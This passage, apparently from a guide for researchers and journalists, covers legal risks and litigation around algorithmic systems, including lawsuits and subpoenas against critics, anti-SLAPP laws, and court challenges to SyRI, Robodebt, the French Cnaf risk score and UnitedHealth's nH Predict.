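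X's suits in Ireland and Singapore can also continue. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking them, and that Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the fight. The group had relied on a clause in X's terms about where disputes must be heard. The court ruled that it had given up the right to invoke the clause by litigating in Ireland for more than a year without mentioning it, according to MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025). A group facing suits in several countries therefore needs one lawyer to read the contract and coordinate the defence from the start.

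Media Matters has faced government investigations as well as the lawsuit from X. The Texas attorney general opened one on the day X sued, as Media Matters recounts, and a federal appeals court ruled for the group in 2025. Media Matters is also fighting an FTC investigation. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Media Matters in February 2026, according to ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

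### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also demand documents from critics it has not sued. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence, were for OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk. In an account reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, the California AI law Encode had worked on. Calvin believes the company used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and says Musk has no involvement with Encode.

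Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that the company wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The Midas Project, another group critical of OpenAI, received an almost identical subpoena demanding all the group's communications with journalists, among others.

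Kwon's explanation would justify asking whether Musk funded either group, but it is much harder to see why a dispute between Musk and OpenAI required a campaigner's private messages about a state bill. Under the federal rules, the recipient of such a subpoena can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and the company must then ask a judge to enforce it. Recipients should keep everything in the meantime, because deleting messages after a subpoena arrives can be an offence.

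### US visa bans

Foreign researchers, unlike American ones, can be threatened with US visa restrictions. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom the government considered responsible for censoring speech in the United States. In December the State Department told consular officers to check whether skilled workers applying for visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety.

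The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) traces what happened next to the European Commission's fine on X that month, which Rubio called an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five people from the country, accusing them of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American viewpoints:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Musk in a letter about penalties under EU law
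- Imran Ahmed, the British head of CCDH, whose group publishes research on hate and presses advertisers to act on it
- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites for the risk of disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse get posts removed

Only Breton had held public office. In its case against the others, the government treats pressure on a company as censorship, though the companies were free to ignore it.

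The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026. It formed in 2022 after Facebook's dispute with the New York University researchers and has about 500 members in 47 countries. Before the suit, some members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising research and advocacy for their viewpoint. He did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation, or say that the government could never act against a foreign official who suppresses speech in America. On 4 November he confirmed that the suspension also covers a provision the two sides had disputed, according to the docket in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, published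 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition.

Ahmed lives in Washington as a permanent resident, so he faced deportation. A judge temporarily blocked his detention in December 2025, a day after he sued over what he called punishment for his research (JURIST, *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*, 2025). On 8 September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed the suit. She thought he might well have valid claims, but a recent appeals ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). She kept his protection in place for five business days so he could appeal. CCDH says it asked her to extend it (*We will not be silenced*, 2026), but it is unclear whether she did.

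The coalition got further than Ahmed partly because an organisation has no visa and cannot be deported. Boasberg reasoned that immigration courts could not hear its complaint, so a federal court had to. Researchers at risk of deportation may therefore do better if an organisation they belong to also challenges the policy.

### Laws against SLAPPs

Most US states have anti-SLAPP laws, but there is no federal one. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show that it will probably win, usually before it can demand the defendant's documents. If the claimant fails, the judge strikes out the claim and the claimant pays the defendant's legal fees. CCDH used this law to end X's contract claims within eight months.

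Media Matters could not use Texas's anti-SLAPP law to seek early dismissal, because the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in 2019 that the law does not apply in federal courts. A claimant with a choice of courts can sue where such protections don't apply.

The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024. Giufrè (2026) explains in *Italy's anti-SLAPP law* that the directive lets defendants ask for early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims and exposes abusive claimants to costs and penalties. It also protects people in the EU against judgments from non-EU courts, which would matter if an American company won a case at home against a European group. But it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Giufrè, whose organisation campaigns for stronger laws, cites an estimate that these make up 8.5% of SLAPPs in Europe.

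EU states had until 7 May 2026 to put the anti-SLAPP directive into national law. By then, seven of the 26 states bound by it had adopted a final act: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden (van Houtert and Pasqua, *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, 2026). Croatia passed its law in June (Delač, *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi*, 2026). On 15 July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Spain and Ireland, the site of many American platforms' European headquarters (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026). Austria still had only a draft on 30 November, when media freedom groups wrote to its parliament asking for tougher penalties (Komarova, *Austria*, 2026).

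The laws and drafts differ a good deal:

| State | Latest known position | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| France | In force since 7 May 2026 | Domestic and cross-border cases |
| Italy | Adopted by October 2026 | Civil cases in which the claimant and target live in different states |
| Croatia | Passed on 10 June 2026 | Leaves out criminal cases |
| Netherlands | Bill before parliament in May 2026 | One change, letting courts require security for costs |
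| Austria | Draft in November 2026 | Domestic and cross-border cases, but not criminal ones |

Justin Borg-Barthet, a law professor at Aberdeen, told the European Parliament that several states had done only the minimum (Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*). For people who investigate algorithms, protection depends on who sues. A platform based in Ireland that sues an Italian group brings a cross-border case even under Italy's narrow definition, but an Italian software supplier that sues a local newspaper over a story about a city's fraud score does not. In England and Wales, members of parliament introduced two anti-SLAPP private members' bills in June (International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression*), but such bills seldom pass without government support.

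### Safe harbours, insurance and shared funds

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow set rules. Many companies make this promise to people who report security flaws, but it may not cover tests for discrimination. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing too, by promising not to sue testers or suspend their accounts. A suspension can end a project as quickly as a lawsuit. Before relying on a promise, researchers should check whether it covers fake accounts, whether they may publish without permission, and whether the company can change the rules during the project.

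Media liability insurance typically pays to defend against defamation and privacy claims. It may exclude breach of contract, which was the main claim against CCDH, and it seldom covers a dispute that began before the policy did. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said insurers turned his group down after OpenAI's subpoena. A group should therefore buy insurance before it first writes to the operator, and ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers claims over scraping and the cost of responding to subpoenas.

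Groups that cannot afford insurance can turn to shared funds. Media Freedom Rapid Response, a European network, offers journalists legal support, and the Digital Freedom Fund pays for digital rights cases. Reporters Shield, a membership scheme launched in 2023, defends news organisations that pay a yearly fee based on their size. It started with money from the US government's aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025, so applicants should ask how much money a fund has left and whether that would last through an appeal.

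## Taking a public authority to court

A public authority has to respond to a lawsuit, but it can ignore a published finding. Newspapers began reporting in late 2016 that Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, was demanding money from people who owed nothing, yet the government kept using the scheme's method for almost three more years. Lawsuits are slow, however, and a group that picks the wrong claimant or the wrong law can spend years on one without getting a useful ruling.

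### Deciding what the case is for

Lawyers can use a case to show that an existing law applies to software. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, told Fraser and Stardust that after one such judgment, other people in the same position can ask the authority to follow the law without suing. Lawyers may also try to extend a law to a harm that lawmakers never considered, which is riskier because a judge may refuse.

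A lost case can also help, as the Melbourne abortion clinic's did. Min Guo, a barrister for the Robodebt claimants, said that after such a defeat a group can argue publicly that the law is not on its side and so has to change. This works only if campaigners are ready to press for a specific reform when the judgment arrives. Otherwise, the group that sued has only created a precedent that the authority can cite. Vicki Sentas, a legal scholar who coordinates a clinic on police powers, warned that litigation can entrench an unjust practice.

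The goal of a case matters most when the authority offers to settle. Someone with a false debt of A$3,000 may reasonably accept its cancellation, and their lawyers must put that person's interests ahead of the campaign's. But if the case settles, no court rules on the system. Terry Carney, who spent many years on the tribunal that reviewed Australian welfare decisions, said that powerful opponents settle cases one by one to avoid such a ruling. Before filing, lawyers should therefore ask each potential claimant what they would do if the authority offered them everything they had lost.

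### Claimants and standing

A claimant needs facts that fit the law and enough stamina to last several years. "It takes over your life," the solicitor Lizzie O'Shea told Fraser and Stardust. The other side may also bring up embarrassing parts of the claimant's past, which seriously deters people who have already been through the criminal courts. One human rights lawyer brings together lawyers, technical experts and people with relevant data to work out legal arguments about likely harms, so that the lawyers can act quickly when a suitable client appears.

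An organisation with standing can spare individuals much of the burden of going to court. Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue on behalf of people if its statutes say it protects their interests. French associations can challenge a national measure that affects the interests they exist to defend. US federal courts are stricter and require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In Australia, seven or more people whose claims share an issue can bring a class action, in which one of them represents the rest.

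Groups can reduce the risk of lacking standing by suing together with individuals. SAVE is a US federal system for checking citizenship and immigration status. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security records, and states began using it to check their voter lists. Those records can be out of date for immigrants who became citizens after getting a Social Security number, so SAVE can flag citizens as possible non-citizens. The League of Women Voters, two of its state chapters, EPIC and several individuals sued the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration in September 2025, according to EPIC's *LawFold*. If a judge finds that an organisation has no injury of its own, one of the individuals may still have standing, and one claimant with standing is usually enough for the case to proceed. Reporters who find people wrongly flagged by a system can therefore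 help by introducing them to lawyers, if those people agree.

### Choosing the legal ground

Few laws mention automated decisions, so lawyers usually adapt older ones. Guo calls this "retrofitting". In one example, an Australian minister wanted to take mobile phones away from people in immigration detention. Their lawyer could find no human right that protected the phones, so he argued that the government may not take property without a law that allows it. He concluded that "property law trumps human rights".

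The lawyers whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed prefer claims that can win damages, because these attract law firms and investors who fund lawsuits for a share of the proceeds. They favour negligence for this reason and because courts have long adapted it to new technology and claimants need not prove what the defendant was thinking. Australian discrimination law is less attractive because its awards are small, judges have been reluctant to develop it, and it developed in response to prejudiced people rather than statistical models. One lawyer finds it easier to prove that a hospital was negligent than that it was racist, even when prejudice caused the negligence.

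A lawyer can also add a public-interest claim to a private one. Michael Rivette, a senior barrister, pleads an established claim to protect his client and adds a more experimental one if it does not harm the first. If both claims fail, an appeal court may be interested in the new argument, so adding it gives the client another chance as well as developing the law. Over 14 years, he and others used this approach in a series of privacy cases to win damages for distress alone under the old law on breach of confidence. A campaign group that is not a party to a case can sometimes get a similar result by filing an amicus brief, a written argument that the court may take into account.

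These tactics suit Australia, which has no national charter of rights, better than Europe, where claimants can rely directly on rights to privacy and equal treatment. Fraser and Stardust found their interviewees through their own networks and then through referrals, and the litigators were the most enthusiastic about litigation. The interviews are good evidence of how experienced lawyers choose cases, but they cannot show how often the tactics work.

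The main grounds for suing a public authority differ in what claimants have to prove and how the authority can respond:

| Ground | What claimants must show | How the authority can respond |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power | That the authority acted without a law allowing it, or against one | Ask parliament to change the law |
| Right to privacy | That the system interferes with private life, after which the state must justify it | Argue that the aim is important and the safeguards adequate |
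| Data protection | That the system breaks a specific duty, such as the limits on automated decisions | Say that an official makes the decision |
| Discrimination | That people with a protected trait fare worse because of that trait or a neutral-looking rule | Dispute the figures, or argue that the rule is justified |
| Negligence or unjust enrichment | That carelessness caused a loss, or that the authority has money it had no right to take | Return the money and deny any further harm |

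Claimants also have to decide whether to challenge the software, the rules for using it or the law behind those rules. In November 2026 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) sued over an arrangement in which police ask benefits offices to check particular people, several thousand times a year. It is challenging both the protocols meant to regulate these exchanges and the law that permits them. If it challenged only the protocols, the government could rewrite them under the same law.

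### Choosing a court and paying for the case

Claimants' choice of court can determine what they get if they win. A tribunal may correct a benefits decision quickly and cheaply, but its ruling may bind nobody else. A higher court can strike down a rule for everyone but will rarely recalculate an individual's benefit.

In France, a group can challenge a national rule even after the short time limit for attacking the original decision has passed. It asks the authority to repeal the rule and, if the authority refuses or stays silent, challenges that refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. The Conseil d'État can also order practical changes. On 5 May 2026, in a case brought by ten associations, it told the government to make its online platform for residence permits work properly and give foreigners effective access to their rights (Fédération des acteurs de la solidarité's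 *Recours sur l’Administration Numérique des Étrangers en France* (2026)).

O'Shea suggested that commercial funders may support an experimental case if winning would open the way to similar claims. They have little reason to fund a case brought only to end a scoring system, since there would be no damages to share. Such cases depend on legal aid, foundations, lawyers who work without pay, or organisations with their own legal staff. David Lindsay, a law professor, pointed out that celebrities' lawsuits have done much to expand privacy rights, especially in Britain. The law develops around the problems of people who can afford to sue, and welfare fraud systems rarely score those people.

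The budget should also cover a campaign, because officials and politicians decide what replaces an unlawful system. In the Netherlands, publicity also brought a new claimant into the case.

### SyRI and the right to privacy

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system that combined personal data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefits, tax or other fraud. Parliament passed the law behind it in 2014 with no votes against, although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had objected to how broad it was. *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020) describes the lawsuit over SyRI from the claimants' side. Merel Hendrickx worked for the litigation project of the Dutch lawyers' group NJCM, and Tijmen Wisman chaired the Platform for the Protection of Civil Rights.

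Their two organisations sued with other civil society groups and recruited two well-known writers who had criticised SyRI. The Platform ran a publicity campaign alongside the case, and one of the claimants appeared on a popular talk show. FNV, the country's largest trade union, heard about the lawsuit this way and joined it in July 2018.

When the union FNV joined the case, the lawyers got an extra round of written argument, which they used to develop their points about the GDPR. FNV also had active members and volunteers in Rotterdam, where the authorities were using SyRI in a poor neighbourhood. Privacy campaigners knew how the system worked but had few contacts among the people it targeted. With the union they handed out leaflets, put up posters and held a neighbourhood meeting, and the local press and politicians took notice. Rotterdam's mayor stopped using SyRI in July 2019, seven months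 before the judgment. Hendrickx and Wisman, who are hardly neutral, call this the first battle they won.

The coalition also gained the support of Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extreme poverty. He learned of the case at a meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund, which was helping to pay for it. He sent the court a brief that warned that many societies were "stumbling zombielike into a digital welfare dystopia". The brief got extensive press coverage, though nobody can tell how much it influenced the judges.

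The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with that right for a legitimate aim such as preventing fraud, but it must balance that aim fairly against the interference. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* adds that a state has a special responsibility for this balance when it applies new technology. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law did not strike a fair balance because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and declared that the law had no binding effect.

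The judges were concerned that people could not defend themselves against a report that marked them as a risk, because the government kept the risk model secret. The judges could not verify how the model selected people either. According to Hendrickx and Wisman, the court held that even people who were not the subject of a SyRI report should be able to check whether the authorities had processed their data on correct grounds.

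Secrecy usually hurts claimants because they need evidence. In a privacy case, however, the state has to justify the interference, and the Dutch government could not show that SyRI's safeguards worked because it refused to reveal how the system made its selections. A group that has failed to obtain a model through FOI requests should therefore consider a privacy claim before giving up, and should keep every refusal letter.

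The same reasoning limited the judgment. The court saw a risk that SyRI could link people to fraud because of poverty or a migration background, but without the model it could not say whether this had happened, so it did not hold that SyRI discriminated against anyone. It left open whether SyRI's reports counted as automated decisions under the GDPR, the point the lawyers had developed after FNV joined. It accepted that the state has good reason to fight fraud and may use new technology to do so, and it did not ban risk profiling.

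A government that loses a case over transparency can therefore try again with a clearer law. In April 2020 the Dutch government said it would not appeal but would keep exploring risk models for social security. Later systems raised some of the same problems.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Robodebt used a fixed rule that anyone could check with a calculator. Australia calculated unemployment benefit by the fortnight, but the tax office held a yearly income total for each job. The scheme spread that total evenly over the period of the job and treated the average as the person's real income in each fortnight.

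Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. For 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly reports no income and claims benefit. For the other 13 she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

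| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a person who had been honest and owed nothing could receive a demand for A$5,850. The scheme relied on averaging income, which is reliable only for people whose income stays steady, and many people who claim unemployment benefit have irregular work. It also left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not answer, the scheme used the average.

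The legal flaw was that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove that they owed money. Lawyers in the government's social services department had advised in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful.

Several tribunal members reached the same conclusion. Carney himself ruled in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. But rulings at that level were not public and did not bind the government in other cases. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where a public decision might have forced it to change the method. Instead it accepted the individual defeats and went on sending demands. Most people never reached a tribunal. Some paid because they assumed the computer was right, and others because the amount seemed too small to fight over.

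Press reports put pressure on the government but did not oblige it to defend the method's legality. Ministers could say that the letters only requested information and that people could correct mistakes. After one welfare recipient criticised the scheme in a newspaper in 2017, the government gave details of her benefit history to a journalist, which was likely to discourage others from speaking out.

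The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. He recommended clearer letters and better support for the people receiving them but did not say that averaging was unlawful. The government then cited his report to defend the scheme. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that officials had misled his office about the legal advice. An ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot order them, and this one relied on the agencies he was investigating to describe their own legal position.

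Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the question to the Federal Court in early 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The government cancelled her debt, which left little for the court to decide. A few months later the lawyers filed a second case, for Deanna Amato. The government had seized her tax refund to pay her supposed debt, so the lawyers also claimed interest on that money. The interest claim helped the case continue when the government dropped her debt too. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and days later it agreed to a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid.

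The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action that same month. Fraser and Stardust credit it with stopping Robodebt, but the order of events suggests that Amato's case did at least as much to end the method. The class action's clearest achievement was the money it won. The plaintiffs claimed that the government had been negligent and had unjustly enriched itself. Fraser and Stardust's interviewees recommend this kind of claim because it brings in money. The parties settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021.

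| What people got | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money the government had collected | About A$751 million |
| Cancellation of debts it had not yet collected | More than A$1 billion |
| Compensation under the first settlement, including legal costs | A$112 million |
| Further compensation, agreed in September 2025 | A$475 million |

Reports often add the first three figures and describe the total as a settlement of about A$1.8 billion. More than half of that was money people had never paid and did not owe. The A$112 million was spread over several hundred thousand people and came to a few hundred dollars each on average.

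The second settlement was more than four times as large because of what the public inquiry uncovered. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first one, he thought the evidence pointed to a huge blunder rather than deliberate wrongdoing. The inquiry then published internal documents showing that officials had been warned. Gordon Legal went back to court and alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers. The government agreed to pay the A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs, if the court approved. It is unclear whether payments have begun. Claimants who settle before seeing the internal documents may accept far too little, but they risk losing at trial if they wait.

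The claimants got most of what they needed, but neither settlement produced a binding judgment on when an agency may rely on an automated estimate, so the law barely changed for later claimants.

### The French family-benefits score

The challenge to the French risk score is harder than either of those cases, because it asks judges to rule on discrimination and on what counts as an automated decision. The national family benefits fund (Caisse nationale des allocations familiales, Cnaf) calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). A high score can lead to a file check or a home visit.

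La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked Cnaf's director to abandon the system. He did not reply, and under French law his silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. They challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État on 15 October. The group includes associations of disabled people, social workers, unemployed people and lawyers. Ten more organisations, including the large union federation CGT, joined later to support the claim. The organisations want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would bind courts in every member state.

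Cnaf publicly defended its scoring algorithm in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The score identifies households likely to have been overpaid by at least €600 over six months, often through honest mistakes. Checks can also reveal that people are owed money. Cnaf says that an official always decides whether to carry out a check, and that the score selects fewer than 1% of all checks.

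That percentage depends heavily on what counts as a check. Cnaf's total of 31.5 million checks for 2024 includes automatic comparisons with other government databases. The checks that people notice and worry about are the 2.5 million in which staff examined documents or met the person. The score selected 6.5% of these, or about 160,000.

Whether the official's role matters depends on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. Cnaf argues that its score is not a decision and that the staff who carry out checks do not see it. In its brief to the Conseil d'État, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the coalition replies that staff receive a list with the highest scores at the top. It quotes minutes from Cnaf's own ethics committee, according to which staff check nearly every file in the top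 1%. For those households, the score practically determines whether they are checked.

The coalition still has to show that being selected for a check affects people significantly. It argues that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, Cnaf would not need it, and processing so much data would therefore be unlawful. This is a good argument that the score affects selection, but it doesn't show that the checks themselves do much harm. Testimony from people who went through home visits or had to repay benefits would help more to show that.

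The evidence on discrimination comes largely from Cnaf. Its statisticians compared all recipients with the 5% of households that had the highest scores in 2024, using both the model then in use, which dates from 2018, and its replacement. Under both models, people who received the minimum income, housing benefit or an allowance for a disabled child were over-represented in the highest-scoring group. Cnaf had given the study to its ethics committee, on which some of the claimants sit, and the coalition filed it with the court in December 2025. Cnaf then argued that the study was not reliable or significant.

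The study covered all recipients, so sampling error is not a convincing objection. A better objection is that Cnaf checks far fewer than 5% of households. In 2021 the score led to 254,158 checks among 13.66 million households, or 1.9%. The coalition answers that the checked households come from the top 5%, so the imbalance is very unlikely to disappear among them. The coalition is probably right, though the study does not directly measure the imbalance among checked households.

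As in Rotterdam, over-representation does not prove that the model makes more errors about these groups, because someone who receives several means-tested benefits has more chances to be overpaid than someone who receives a fixed allowance. Cnaf makes a similar argument when it says that its targeting is bound to affect low-income households more than wealthier ones. The coalition treats this as an admission, because French law also prohibits discrimination against people made vulnerable by their economic situation. The Conseil d'État would then have to decide whether recovering overpayments justifies the difference.

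The coalition also alleges direct discrimination, because the model uses some protected characteristics to raise people's scores. Cnaf responds that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The coalition replies persuasively that using a disability to work out what somebody is owed does not disadvantage them, whereas using it to choose whom to investigate does. An earlier brief published by the social workers' association ANAS argues that targeting single-parent families discriminates by sex (La Quadrature du Net).

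Cnaf changed the model while the case was under way. Since January 2026 it has used a version that leaves out nationality, gender, address and data on earlier checks. On 15 January it published the code, including the weight of each variable, so anyone can see which facts raise a score. Neither of the new version's two lists of variables includes single parenthood. But people who receive an allowance for raising a child without the other parent's support are still over-represented among the highest scores, which suggests that other variables act as proxies for it.

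Five days after publishing the current code, Cnaf filed a brief that still defended keeping it secret and did not mention the publication. The older model, which was in use when Cnaf refused to abandon the system, remained secret. La Quadrature du Net requested it on 28 January.

An authority that replaces a system during a lawsuit can argue that the case concerns something it no longer uses. The coalition prepared for this by adding a fallback claim. If the judges find that the original refusal was lawful, the coalition asks them to strike down the system because of the new model, which French courts have been able to do since a 2021 ruling. Lawyers elsewhere may want to check whether they can amend a claim this way, since agencies often revise their models.

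Members of the Assemblée nationale cited the lawsuit in an amendment that would have required checks to be random, regardless of income, family situation or benefits received, unless the authorities had a specific sign of fraud. Cnaf objects that random selection would change how much each group is checked. That is the purpose of the proposal, but random checks would also find fewer overpayments for the same amount of work.

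Another reform may weaken the case for scoring. Employers and public bodies now supply much of the income information that recipients used to enter themselves, and they confirm 96% of these pre-filled declarations without changes, according to Cnaf (2026). If there are fewer errors to find, Cnaf will find it harder to show that it needs to score 13 million households every month.

The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled. If it refers the case to the EU court, as the coalition wants, the claimants will probably wait more than a year for an answer, and Cnaf could keep scoring people in the meantime.

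## Taking a company to court

The claimants who defeated SyRI made the Dutch state justify its intrusion into their private lives. Companies seldom have to do this. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, and the US Constitution mostly restrains government, so an American patient cannot sue a private insurer for denying her due process. European claimants can also use the GDPR and equality laws, which apply directly to companies. For most harms, though, claimants rely on the ordinary law of contracts, products and unfair trading. In the US, the Constitution is more likely to help the defendant, as when a chatbot company claims that free speech protects its software's output.

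### Arbitration, and who made the decision

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Such terms often ban group claims too. Medical practices sued UnitedHealth, Aetna and other insurers over "repricing" technology, which the insurers use to work out what to pay for care. In March 2026 the judge sent several of the practices' claims to arbitration and put them on hold in court, according to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2026). A mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the chatbot company Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100.

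Before planning a case, lawyers should find out exactly which terms the client accepted and when. A minor can often cancel a contract, and a relative who sues for their own loss may never have agreed to any terms.

The other common obstacle is that the maker of a hiring tool and the employer using it can each blame the other. The maker says that the employer made the decision, and the employer says that it followed the tool. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. That helps someone suing an employer, but it doesn't settle when the maker is liable.

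### The main legal grounds

| Ground | What claimants must show | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | That the company treated them worse because of a protected trait, or used a method that puts people with that trait at a disadvantage without good reason | They need results for many people, and the company can defend the method as a business necessity |
| Breach of contract | That the company broke a promise in its terms or policy | The company wrote the terms and may have promised little |
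| Consumer protection | That the company deceived customers or treated them unfairly | Private claimants often have to prove a financial loss |
| Product liability | That a defective design or a missing warning caused an injury | The company may call its software a service or speech, or blame something else for the injury |

Disparate impact is the American legal term for discrimination that claimants can prove without showing that anyone intended it, which makes it well suited to cases about software. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves more of them to private claimants and the states.

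Product liability law is changing faster in Europe than in the United States. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that expressly treat software, including AI, as a product. The rules will cover products that reach the market after that date. American claimants still have to argue case by case that software is a product.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In March 2023 STAT, an American health news site, reported on nH Predict, a tool owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former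 insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry.

That November the estates of two patients brought a class action in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawyers got facts from the reporting that they could hardly have got from their clients, because a family can learn from a refusal letter that cover has ended but not that staff had a target to meet.

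The evidence does not support the "90% error rate" for which the case is widely known. The claimants allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. According to Potter, they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but the sickest patients may be unable to.

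Potter's figures for all private Medicare plans in 2023 are more useful. Patients appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten. The two appeal rates are so different that they probably measure different things, and a reporter should find out what each one covers before quoting either.

UnitedHealth has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to decide coverage. In court, UnitedHealth denied using the tool at all, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in which Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case.

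Tunheim first had to decide whether the patients had sued too early, because none had finished the four-stage appeals process of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. He excused them from finishing it for two reasons. Patients who went without care while they appealed could suffer harm that no later payment would repair. They also alleged that UnitedHealth made the process pointless by issuing a new refusal whenever a patient won and by paying the few claims that neared the last stage, so that no case ever became ready for a judge. At this point in the lawsuit, he had to assume that the allegations were true.

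Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims, because federal Medicare rules override state laws on the same subject. To rule on bad faith, for instance, a court would have to judge whether UnitedHealth's way of deciding insurance claims was reasonable, which the federal rules already govern. The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, and a judge would not need to apply Medicare's standards to check whether the company had kept that promise.

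The surviving claims therefore depend on one sentence in documents that every customer received. Anyone investigating an insurer should read the policy early and look for promises about who makes decisions. But a company can defeat future claims of this kind by rewriting the sentence to mention software.

The claimants want damages for overpaid premiums, among other things. They argue that a policy is worth less if software makes the decisions instead of doctors. This argument suits a class action because it applies equally to everyone who paid a premium, whereas proving that each refusal was medically wrong would take thousands of separate inquiries. The argument also gave UnitedHealth a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The claimants objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition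 to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known of their theory since 2023 and had raised the defence more than a year after the deadline. A magistrate judge let the company add the defence anyway on 1 September 2026, as the *Scheduling Order* (2026) records.

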